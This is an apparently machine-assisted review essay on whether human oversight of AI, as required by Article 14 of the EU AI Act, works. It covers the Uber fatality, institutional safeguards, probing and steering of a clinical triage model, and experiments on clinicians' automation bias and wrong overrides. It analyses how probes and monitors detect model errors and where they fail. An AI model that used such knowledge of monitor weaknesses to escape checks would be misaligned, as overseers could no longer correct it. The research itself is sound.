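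In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking down. The driver failed to detect the car's error, but according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for her to correct the error. Uber's software had also disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish questions whether anyone should have given her such a job.

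Crootof and colleagues give a clearer example of the second claim. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The algorithm's maker insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, even if she has good reason to think the score is wrong because the patient has cancer. She can formally override the score but may not dare to, and training her to detect more errors wouldn't make overriding it any safer.

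### Overseeing the overseers

Laux also doubts that overseers are reliable, and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He borrows the idea of *institutionalised distrust* from democratic theory, which holds that people can trust a government more when elections, courts and divided powers guard against bad rulers. AI oversight would likewise be more trustworthy if it didn't depend on one person's skill and honesty.

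He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who help to make a decision, from second-degree overseers, who review it afterwards. A doctor who weighs an AI system's advice before choosing a treatment is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who later examines a year of such treatments is a second-degree one. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux offers six safeguards:

- Institutions justify their use of AI and their oversight of it, preferably with tests of how overseers perform.
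- Auditors rotate, so that they don't become too close to the companies they audit.
- Groups make some decisions instead of individuals.
- No single oversight body has too much power.
- People can appeal against decisions and hold overseers to account.
- Institutions publish how their oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux admits that these can conflict. An auditor who moves on every year is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a system fails. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. He doubts that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches would improve accuracy much, because two people are too few to pool their judgement. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but two reviewers who disagree have no majority to settle the matter.

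He expects his safeguards to improve overseers' incentives more than their competence. One measure he suggests considering, liability for overseers who fail through intent or negligence, could make the problem of blame worse. Liability may be fair for a nurse who ignores the queue, but a court would have to establish what she was able to see and do before it could decide whether she was negligent or powerless.

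The table shows how the main remedies bear on the two claims.

| Remedy | If overseers miss errors | If overseers see errors but can't correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before adoption (Green) | Measure how many they miss and can stop a bad system | Help if the test copies real permissions and penalties |
| A stated role (Crootof and colleagues) | Gives designers a goal, but doesn't improve detection itself | Helps if the role is to correct errors, because she then needs the power to do so |
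| A right to override without penalty | No effect | Answers the claim directly |
| Review by second-degree overseers (Laux) | Can find patterns that individuals miss, usually after the first harm | Helps if reviewers receive her reports and can act on them |
| Liability for those who chose or built the system | Gives them a reason to improve the design | Relieves her of unfair blame, but doesn't by itself help the patient |

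### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of oversight point out that a weak check can still prevent a lot of harm. Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't respond. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

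An error rate of 44% is very bad, but it may still be a large improvement. Suppose reviewers received 1,000 accusations, of which 930 were false, and upheld all 70 true ones. If 44% of the accusations they upheld were false, they upheld only 55 false ones and rejected the other 875. The real improvement may have been much smaller, because reviewers may have received a different mix of cases.

Green could accept all this and still object to comparing the overseen tool with the tool alone. Suppose nurses who sort messages themselves catch 85 of 100 emergencies in time, the triage tool alone catches 70, and the tool with an overseer catches 78. Adding the overseer means eight more emergencies are caught in time than with the tool alone. But if the clinic bought the tool only because an overseer would watch it, seven fewer are caught in time than before. The value of a weak check therefore depends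 on whether the alternative is the same system without a check or no system.

Another reply is that people need a human to turn to when an automated decision has harmed them. Many of the people MiDAS accused never saw its questionnaires, because it sent them to mailboxes that nobody checked. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, though Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. Green adds that such rights rely on the injured person to complain, often after the harm has occurred.

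This is a good argument against removing people altogether, which Green doesn't propose. But it supports a right of appeal more than a duty to monitor the system. The person who hears an appeal need not have done the monitoring, and may judge better if she hasn't.

Defenders can also argue that the evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. Crootof and colleagues, who are critics themselves, give examples of better regulation. American rules for automatic train control require designers to keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her before she must act, and tell her why the system has acted. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator required control rooms to reflect the best knowledge of human factors, and its design guidelines now run to 563 pages.

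These rules address the failures that Elish describes. But Crootof and colleagues describe only what the rules require and don't report how many errors operators catch under them. They also acknowledge that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile where lives aren't at stake. Green agrees that better design could improve oversight, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that design can fully solve the problem, and he thinks that even perfect overseers would lend respectability to systems that are unjust when they work correctly.

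### What would count as proof

Green has said fairly clearly what evidence he would accept. Experiments with the particular system and its intended users must show that those users can perform the oversight and that the system improves their decisions. No result would be enough for uses that he considers unjust in themselves.

Defenders who argue that even a weak check helps need to compare the system's results with and without an overseer, counting the correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. If overseers with good training, enough time and real authority still did not improve results, the defence that only bad design is at fault would fail. Defenders who point to appeals need to show how many wrong decisions people get reversed, and whether this happens before the harm is permanent.

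Elish's claim is about blame, so testing whether people detect errors can't settle it. The accidents she studied show that operators can be blamed for failures they only partly controlled, but a few famous cases can't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need a broad sample of AI failures, including ones that never made the news, with a record of who knew about each error, who could have corrected it and who was blamed.

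## Whether finding an error inside a model makes it correctable

Sceptics and defenders of oversight mandates both assume that a person has to catch a model's mistakes. A provider could rely less on overseers if it could find and correct a mistake inside the model before anyone saw the output. Basu and colleagues tried this, with limited success, on much the same task that the clinic's triage tool performs.

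A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its *hidden states*, and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces each word. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict something about the text, such as whether it describes an emergency. *Steering* means altering the hidden states while the model runs to change what it writes, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers called a direction. Steering is an attempt to correct the output without a human, whereas a probe can at best detect an error.

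### What the probe detected and what the model wrote

The study used 400 short cases. One physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid patients. Three physicians judged each case and found hazards in 144, including severe allergic reactions, drug interactions and breaches of privacy.

The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small general-purpose model. It wrote a free-text reply to each case, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a *sensitivity* of 45%. It also raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

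The researchers then trained probes on Qwen's hidden states, using the physicians' judgements as the right answers, and tested them on cases held back from training. They measured *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The best probe scored 0.982, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Four ways to change the answer

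If a model's hidden states contain the information, an intervention might get the model to act on it. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the intervention makes right, and the *disruption rate* is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. Basu and colleagues report both rates for hazards only, so here a correction is a missed hazard that the model now flags, and a disruption is a flagged hazard that it now misses.

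The researchers tried *concept steering* on a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts. They could read how active each concept was and reset it by hand. Oddly, the best setting for the hazard-related concepts was off. Switching off random concepts worked about as well, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general.

The other three methods used Qwen. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that translates hidden states into a larger set of features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret. The researchers used one to find 3,695 features associated with hazards, then amplified the top 20. *Activation patching* took the average hidden state for flagged hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and added the difference to the model at layer 22 of 28. *Truthfulness separator vector* (TSV) steering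 did nearly the same at layer 23, so the study tested fewer than four distinct ideas.

| Method, at its best reported setting | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (physician-written cases only) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | −8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | +11 |
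| TSV steering | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | +15 |

In the best case, TSV steering raised the number of hazards Qwen flagged from 65 to 80 out of 144 (45% to 56%). It corrected 19 misses but lost 4 hazards that Qwen had previously flagged, and the model still missed 64. The gain appeared only with strong steering. At a tenth of the strength, TSV steering corrected five hazards and lost five, and a random direction did about as well. At half strength, it clearly beat a random direction, which gained three hazards and lost nine. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at full strength.

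### How large the gap is

Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's sensitivity of 45% from the probe's AUROC of 98% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the information encoded in the model and its output. This difference doesn't measure anything, because AUROC describes how well a probe ranks cases across all possible cut-offs, while sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off, regardless of false alarms.

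The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison. The best probe classified 385 of 400 cases correctly (96.25%). Even if all 15 of its errors were missed hazards, it still caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. So there was a real gap, but its size also depends on how one counts Qwen's detections.

The program that scored Qwen's replies was too strict. It counted a reply as a miss when Qwen wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" rather than "call your doctor", which Qwen often did because its instructions described the message as shared by a care coordinator. With a refined version of the program, Qwen's measured sensitivity rose to 73% (105 of 144). The gap between the probe's sensitivity and Qwen's is then between 17 and 27 points, depending on how many of the probe's errors were missed hazards. Some of the remaining gap may also come from the scoring, because 21 of the hazards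 concerned privacy, and a sensible reply to those might not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

Another doubt is about what the probe learned. Hazards made up 66% of the physician-written cases but only 6% of the real messages, so a probe could do well by recognising who wrote the text. A hazard chosen at random was physician-written 92% of the time, and a harmless case 27% of the time. A classifier that knew only the source would therefore score

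0.92 × 0.73 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.27 + 0.08 × 0.73) ≈ 0.83,

where the second term gives half credit for pairs from the same source. The researchers report no control for this, either in the main text or in the appendix.

The source of the cases can't explain the whole result, however. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misranked just under 2% of all pairs of hazardous and harmless cases. In 24% of the pairs, a physician wrote both cases. Even if every mistake fell among those pairs, the probe would have ranked about 92% of them correctly. But pairs of real messages make up only 6% of the total, so the probe could have ranked as few as 70% of them correctly and still reached the same overall score.

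A clinic would need the probe to work on real messages. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) concludes that probes can monitor medical answers within one dataset but cannot yet serve as the only safety check across different collections of questions.

It is also doubtful that the probe revealed knowledge that Qwen failed to act on. A probe at the first layer, where the model has barely processed the words, already scored 0.96, so much of the signal may lie in the vocabulary of the messages. The probe had also learned from hundreds of cases labeled with the physicians' answers, whereas Qwen had not. A classifier can detect the hazard from Qwen's hidden states, but this does not show that Qwen had identified the danger to the patient.

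### Weak points in the steering tests

For the two most successful methods, Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the 65 flagged and 79 missed hazards and tested it on the same cases. With 3,584 numbers in each hidden state and only 144 cases, a direction can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), one steering method raised the model's score during training but did no better than a random push of the same size on 12 new tasks. The true correction rate of TSV steering may therefore be below 24%, which would strengthen Basu and colleagues' pessimism about steering.

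The strict counting could also have inflated the result. At least 40 of the 79 "misses" already contained urgent advice in other words, so the direction may partly represent the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", and some of the 19 corrections might only be changes of wording. The researchers say the counting rule doesn't bias the comparison because it applied equally with and without steering, but that is true only if steering didn't change the wording.

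The study's most important omission is how many harmless cases Qwen still cleared after steering. It had correctly cleared 216 before. If steering simply made the model more likely to flag any case, it could have turned 24% of those into false alarms as well. That would mean about 52 extra urgent messages for 15 more hazards caught. A clinic might accept that, but it would need to know, and the reported 6% disruption rate doesn't include these false alarms.

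The sparse autoencoder's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Pushing on its features changed none of the outputs at either strength, and neither did pushing on random features. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The push may also have been too weak, or it may not have taken effect. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), two of seven runs showed an effect of exactly zero until the push was scaled to each model's own activity. But strong pushes in that study often produced garbled, repetitive text, so pushing harder is not a reliable remedy.

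### Where steering fails and where it works

Several later studies found the same difficulty with better controls. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with only 72% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common class. None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved the answers to 1,273 test questions. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so the steering method itself worked. Liu suggests that the signal of failure overlaps with the signals the model needs to reason, so changing one disrupts the other.

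*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found that steering corrected none of the wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. One likely reason is that steering adds the same direction for every question, which can't supply the particular name or date each one needs. The paper also found that in the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own words detected errors better than a probe did, so looking inside a model isn't always the best way to detect errors either.

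The direction in a model's hidden states that best detects something may not be the best one for changing it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small model about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated real from invented places perfectly, but adding the direction that separated them made the model invent answers more often. Turning another detection direction 15 degrees towards one that produces refusals worked better. The model then declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible invented names, with few wrong refusals.

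Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, confirmed the mismatch between detection and steering in three models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions while holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed, so that no direction could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness, the best detection direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of a direction computed as a simple difference between averages.

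Steering has worked much better when the desired change is the same in every case. Galeone and colleagues completely switched off an unwanted formatting habit using one direction. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), a published steering method raised the number of questions a model declined from 132 to 316 out of 400. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, which declined between 7% and 66.5% of questions depending on the steering.

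Declining to answer removes a wrong answer without supplying the right one. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering raised the rate at which models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points for errors they were unsure of, but by only 2 to 5 points for errors they repeated consistently. A triage tool steered this way might help by passing doubtful messages to the nurse unsorted, but it would still mark as routine the urgent messages it misjudges most consistently.

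Two studies challenge the idea that steering can't correct errors. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tested models that answered correctly from a patient's record and then faced a user who insisted on a false version of it. Steering switched on only when detectors found a false claim or pressure from the user. In 600 such exchanges, a model with 4 billion parameters kept its correct answer longer with steering than without it in 551 and dropped it sooner in 12. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 487 and 48. Steering hardly changed ordinary answers. These results are impressive, but the models only had to keep a correct answer they had already given.

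Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer the closer parallel to triage in *ASA*. They studied a model that often failed to call an outside tool, such as a search engine, although a probe could detect almost perfectly when it needed one. They used the probe's output to choose whether to push the model towards using a tool, away from it, or not at all. The model's F1 score, which falls with both missed and needless calls and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.50, and false alarms fell from 15% to 5%. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they kept the data for calculating directions separate from the test data.

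Flagging a message is also a yes-or-no choice, so a method of this kind might correct more triage errors than TSV steering did. Experiments on two small models with a few fixed directions can't establish the "fundamental limitations" of steering that Basu and colleagues suggest. The tool-calling result also makes such limitations less likely, though an F1 score of 0.50 is still far from reliable.

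### Training and larger models

Basu and colleagues tested only changes made while the model runs, and suggest that further training may work better. Liu found a modest benefit from a small trained network that adjusted the model's hidden states separately for each case. The network fixed 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 percentage points. Asking the model each question ten times and taking the most common answer gained 7.4 points without looking inside the model, but took ten times as much computation.

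In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a 12-billion-parameter model. The probes marked claims that were probably false, and the model earned rewards for retracting or correcting them, as judged by the probes. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the retrained model making fewer false claims initially. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which reduced false claims in the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. A company that deployed the retrained model without the probes would therefore lose most of the benefit.

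In a narrow task, training can completely close the gap between a model's knowledge and its actions. In *OraclePhys* (2026), a model could predict how a described change would affect a building's behavior, but did worse when it had to apply the change itself. Training on 4,000 examples of the second task removed the difference. But answers in structural engineering can be calculated, while a clinic would need reliable labels for thousands of messages to close the gap this way.

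Evidence on the largest models is thin, partly because outside researchers usually can't see their hidden states. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' written reasoning about cancer treatment with their final decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision left it out. This gap is much smaller than the one in Qwen, but it measures what models write rather than what a probe can extract. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) found that, in systems that look up documents, larger models had a wider gap between noticing a contradiction and handling it safely, so using a larger model won't necessarily solve the problem.

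### What regulators can conclude

Basu and colleagues call for evidence of correction because they think the AI Act and the FDA's guidance assume that errors in a transparent system can be corrected. This is not a natural reading of the AI Act, since Article 14 requires that a person be able to override an output, not that anyone repair the model's internals.

A nurse who sees that a message is in the wrong queue can move it without steering the model. The study had no overseers, so it can't show how many of Qwen's 79 misses a nurse would have corrected.

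The researchers point out that a probe could also be useful without steering, by sending doubtful cases to a human. In a similar test by Liu, a model's accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points when it answered only the 60% of questions on which a probe was most confident, although steering had failed on the same questions. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 60 of them hazardous, and a probe catches 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A nurse would have to read a manageable 101 messages, 54 hazardous and 47 harmless.

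This reply refutes the claim that Article 14 depends on correcting models from the inside, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence. The probe's 90% figure is a guess until someone tests it on the clinic's own messages, and a flag helps only if the nurse acts on it correctly. If Article 14 requires demonstrated ability, the provider has to show both the probe's performance on those messages and that the nurse responds correctly to its flags.

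The researchers' demand applies most strongly when a provider argues that automatic correction reduces the need for human oversight. An assessor should then ask for correction and disruption rates on new cases, including harmless ones. A company that builds its triage tool on another firm's closed model may be unable to offer a probe or steering, because it can't see the model's hidden states. It would have to show that its nurses can find the errors by reading the messages.

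## Whether people who can see an error put it right

If software flags a message as doubtful, a nurse still has to read it, decide that the label is wrong and change it. Many experiments have studied how people, mostly doctors, respond to faulty AI advice, but almost all record only the final decision. A doctor who gives the AI's wrong answer may have missed the error, or may have suspected it and deferred anyway.

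### How often wrong outputs get past people

In a randomised crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans. They diagnosed every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. Their average accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with the AI. In the 8,000 readings with the AI, they made 290 mistakes. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician gave the right diagnosis without it. The researchers attributed those mistakes to automation bias.

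The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in two thirds of those, so the 45.5% is not the share of the AI's errors that they accepted. But they were poor judges of their own reliance. All 20 of the clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. The screen had shown how confident the AI was in each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned everyone beforehand not to trust the low-confidence ones, yet the AI misled them most often on those. If Article 14's duty to enable awareness of automation bias means giving warnings, this is fairly strong evidence that warnings aren't enough.

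More training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because only half of their cases had planted errors, their scores on those cases probably fell by about twice the 11.6-point difference. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem.

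Trust built up beforehand can make the effect much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these figures don't describe any real product.

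People also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that suggested diagnoses while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion made the same error in 29 of 51 cases (57%). Doctors who couldn't see it made that error in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference could be due to chance. The second group's results suggest that the AI did not cause all 29 errors in the first. An overseer will tend to miss an AI's error on a hard case that she would have got wrong herself.

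One remedy is to hide the outputs most likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the misleading cases and lost only 3.2% of the helpful ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar approach with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions restored much of it. But when the AI's prediction was withheld, clinicians were more likely to fail to treat patients who needed it. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A triage tool that passes doubtful messages to a nurse unsorted could have the same effect, unless the screen makes clear that an unsorted message may still be urgent.

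### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who are given biased AI predictions. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they showed clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some cases came with predictions from AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who wasn't involved in the study, made the same point in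 MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

A highlighted patch on an X-ray gives a doctor little reasoning to dispute, whereas a language model can write out reasons that she can compare with what she knows. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

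Radiologists were most accurate when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

The researchers' figures give only weak support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw hardly any explanation, so the reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often with step-by-step reasoning, and the model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned this way, compared with 15 otherwise. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for the model's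 accuracy, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all versions of the output were right or all were wrong.

The radiologists also did not seem to judge the output by the quality of its reasoning. When the step-by-step version reached the right diagnosis, they followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was faulty.

Radiologists did worst with the list of alternatives, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that a second option on the screen would remind a doctor of pre-eclampsia. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. But the comparison is rough, because the model's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases in this format and in only four or five in the others. The two or three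 extra cases may have been harder for radiologists too.

These experiments measured whether explanations changed people's decisions. They didn't test whether anyone understood why the model had gone wrong, so they leave open whether a doctor who understood would correct more errors.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded people's doubts separately from their decisions. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 educational videos on their own. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 valid seeded errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that its scores had been changed.

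The experts disagreed with 44% of the seeded errors and 10% of the correct scores. They detected 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. Yet they changed their own scores about as often after seeing a seeded error (21%) as after seeing a correct score (17%).

The detection without revision that Dong and colleagues describe isn't necessarily a failure to correct errors, since an expert who has already given a video the right score should keep it when the AI's score is wrong. Experts who overlooked a seeded error also mostly kept their own scores. Of the revisions they made after seeing one, only 17% moved towards the false score and away from the right one. This supports Green's suggestion that people should make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. However, a nurse who sorts every message herself before she sees the tool's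 label saves no time by using it.

In a trial of AI support in primary care, the software checked what clinicians had documented and raised a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports an expert review of 1,000 of these alerts. The experts rated 918 of the AI's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered only 284 of their decisions clinically justified. The errors were the clinicians' own, not the AI's, and some clinicians may never have read the alert or may have lacked the time to act on it. Still, a provider can't assume that an alert will lead a clinician to take the right action.

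Even a person who acts on an error may have to do more than reject the output. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined clinical AI that works through a patient's case in stages, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Without intervention, the AI resolved its first error by the next stage 24% of the time. Simply rejecting the output did little better, resolving 16% to 32% of first errors depending on where the cases came from. A structured correction resolved 67% to 79%.

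However, a new and potentially unsafe problem followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of the bare rejections. This may be because the corrections kept the AI relying on evidence that was soon out of date. Reviewers judged that 9% of the corrections themselves introduced a risk. For AI of this kind, a "reject" button may satisfy the wording of Article 14(4)(d) but leave most errors uncorrected.

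### Why people may not override

Overseers may also fail to override an AI because they don't see doing so as their job. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Later interviews showed that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and that there was a need for guidance on when to override. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, some of these overseers may have lacked fitting intentions rather than knowledge.

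They may also have had little chance to notice. A recommendation to hire one man instead of one woman can look reasonable, and the bias shows only across many recommendations. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of something to monitor over days or weeks, using combined data. *Check the box!*, another experiment on recruitment, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's advice affected the quality of their decisions. But checking each output thoroughly won't reveal a pattern if nobody sees the outputs together.

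### Wrong overrides

People who intervene also overturn correct outputs. In Yi, Chae and colleagues' *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images without AI and again three months later with it. The AI's diagnosis differed from their original one in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, correctly in 379, and rejected it in 104, correctly in only 33. Junior trainees did worst, with only 8 of their 48 rejections correct.

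Experience doesn't always prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners looking for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision that the AI agreed with.

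The counts in the knee, ear and endoscopy studies allow an estimate of how often people corrected the AI's wrong outputs and overrode its right ones.

| Task | AI alone correct | People with AI correct | Correction rate | Disruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 91% | 96% | 67% | 0.7% |
| Ear images | 95% | 90% | 51–58% | About 8% |
| Endoscopy | About 85% | About 74% | About 36% | About 19% |

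In the ear study, people corrected more than half of the AI's errors and disrupted only about one in twelve of its correct outputs, yet they did worse than the AI alone. The AI was right so often that even a low disruption rate did more harm than the corrections did good. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people have a correction rate *c* and a disruption rate *d*, they improve on its accuracy only if

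(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *d*.

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the correction rate must therefore be more than 19 times the disruption rate. In the ear study, it was about seven times the disruption rate. In the knee study, where the AI was right 91% of the time, the ratio needed to be ten and was about a hundred.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is closer to the clinic with the triage tool, because most of its participants were nurses. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations. The researchers also counted 112 of 680 correct ones as rejected, although 26 of those had no recorded answer. At these rates, people would improve on an AI's accuracy only if the AI were wrong about a quarter of the time or more, even if they replaced every wrong recommendation they rejected with the right one.

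This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. A nurse might reasonably move ten harmless messages to the urgent queue to catch one case of pre-eclampsia. Her overall accuracy would fall, but her patients would probably be safer.

### When people and AI do better together

Gaube and colleagues describe three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is for a person to be able to take over when the system fails, the second is for the person to catch its errors, and the third is *synergy*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Participants in the knee study achieved synergy with the AI, but those in the ear study didn't, although they improved from 64% correct alone to 90% with the AI.

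The ear study is closer to the usual result. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on tasks such as writing. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about newer language models. But Spitzer and colleagues also found that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of their groups of radiologists.

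This is a problem for oversight mandates, because as AI improves, overseers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly change. Overseers may still be useful, though. Matching the better of the human or the AI working alone is a demanding benchmark, and a hospital often can't let the AI decide alone. An average can also hide the rare emergencies that matter most.

### What the final decision doesn't reveal

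Of these 14 experiments on people, only the one by Dong and colleagues reports separately whether participants noticed an error and what they did next. The primary care trial comes close, but software detected the errors, and the trial doesn't show whether clinicians read its alerts. The study of AI-drafted replies that the PcMED Project summarises has the same gap.

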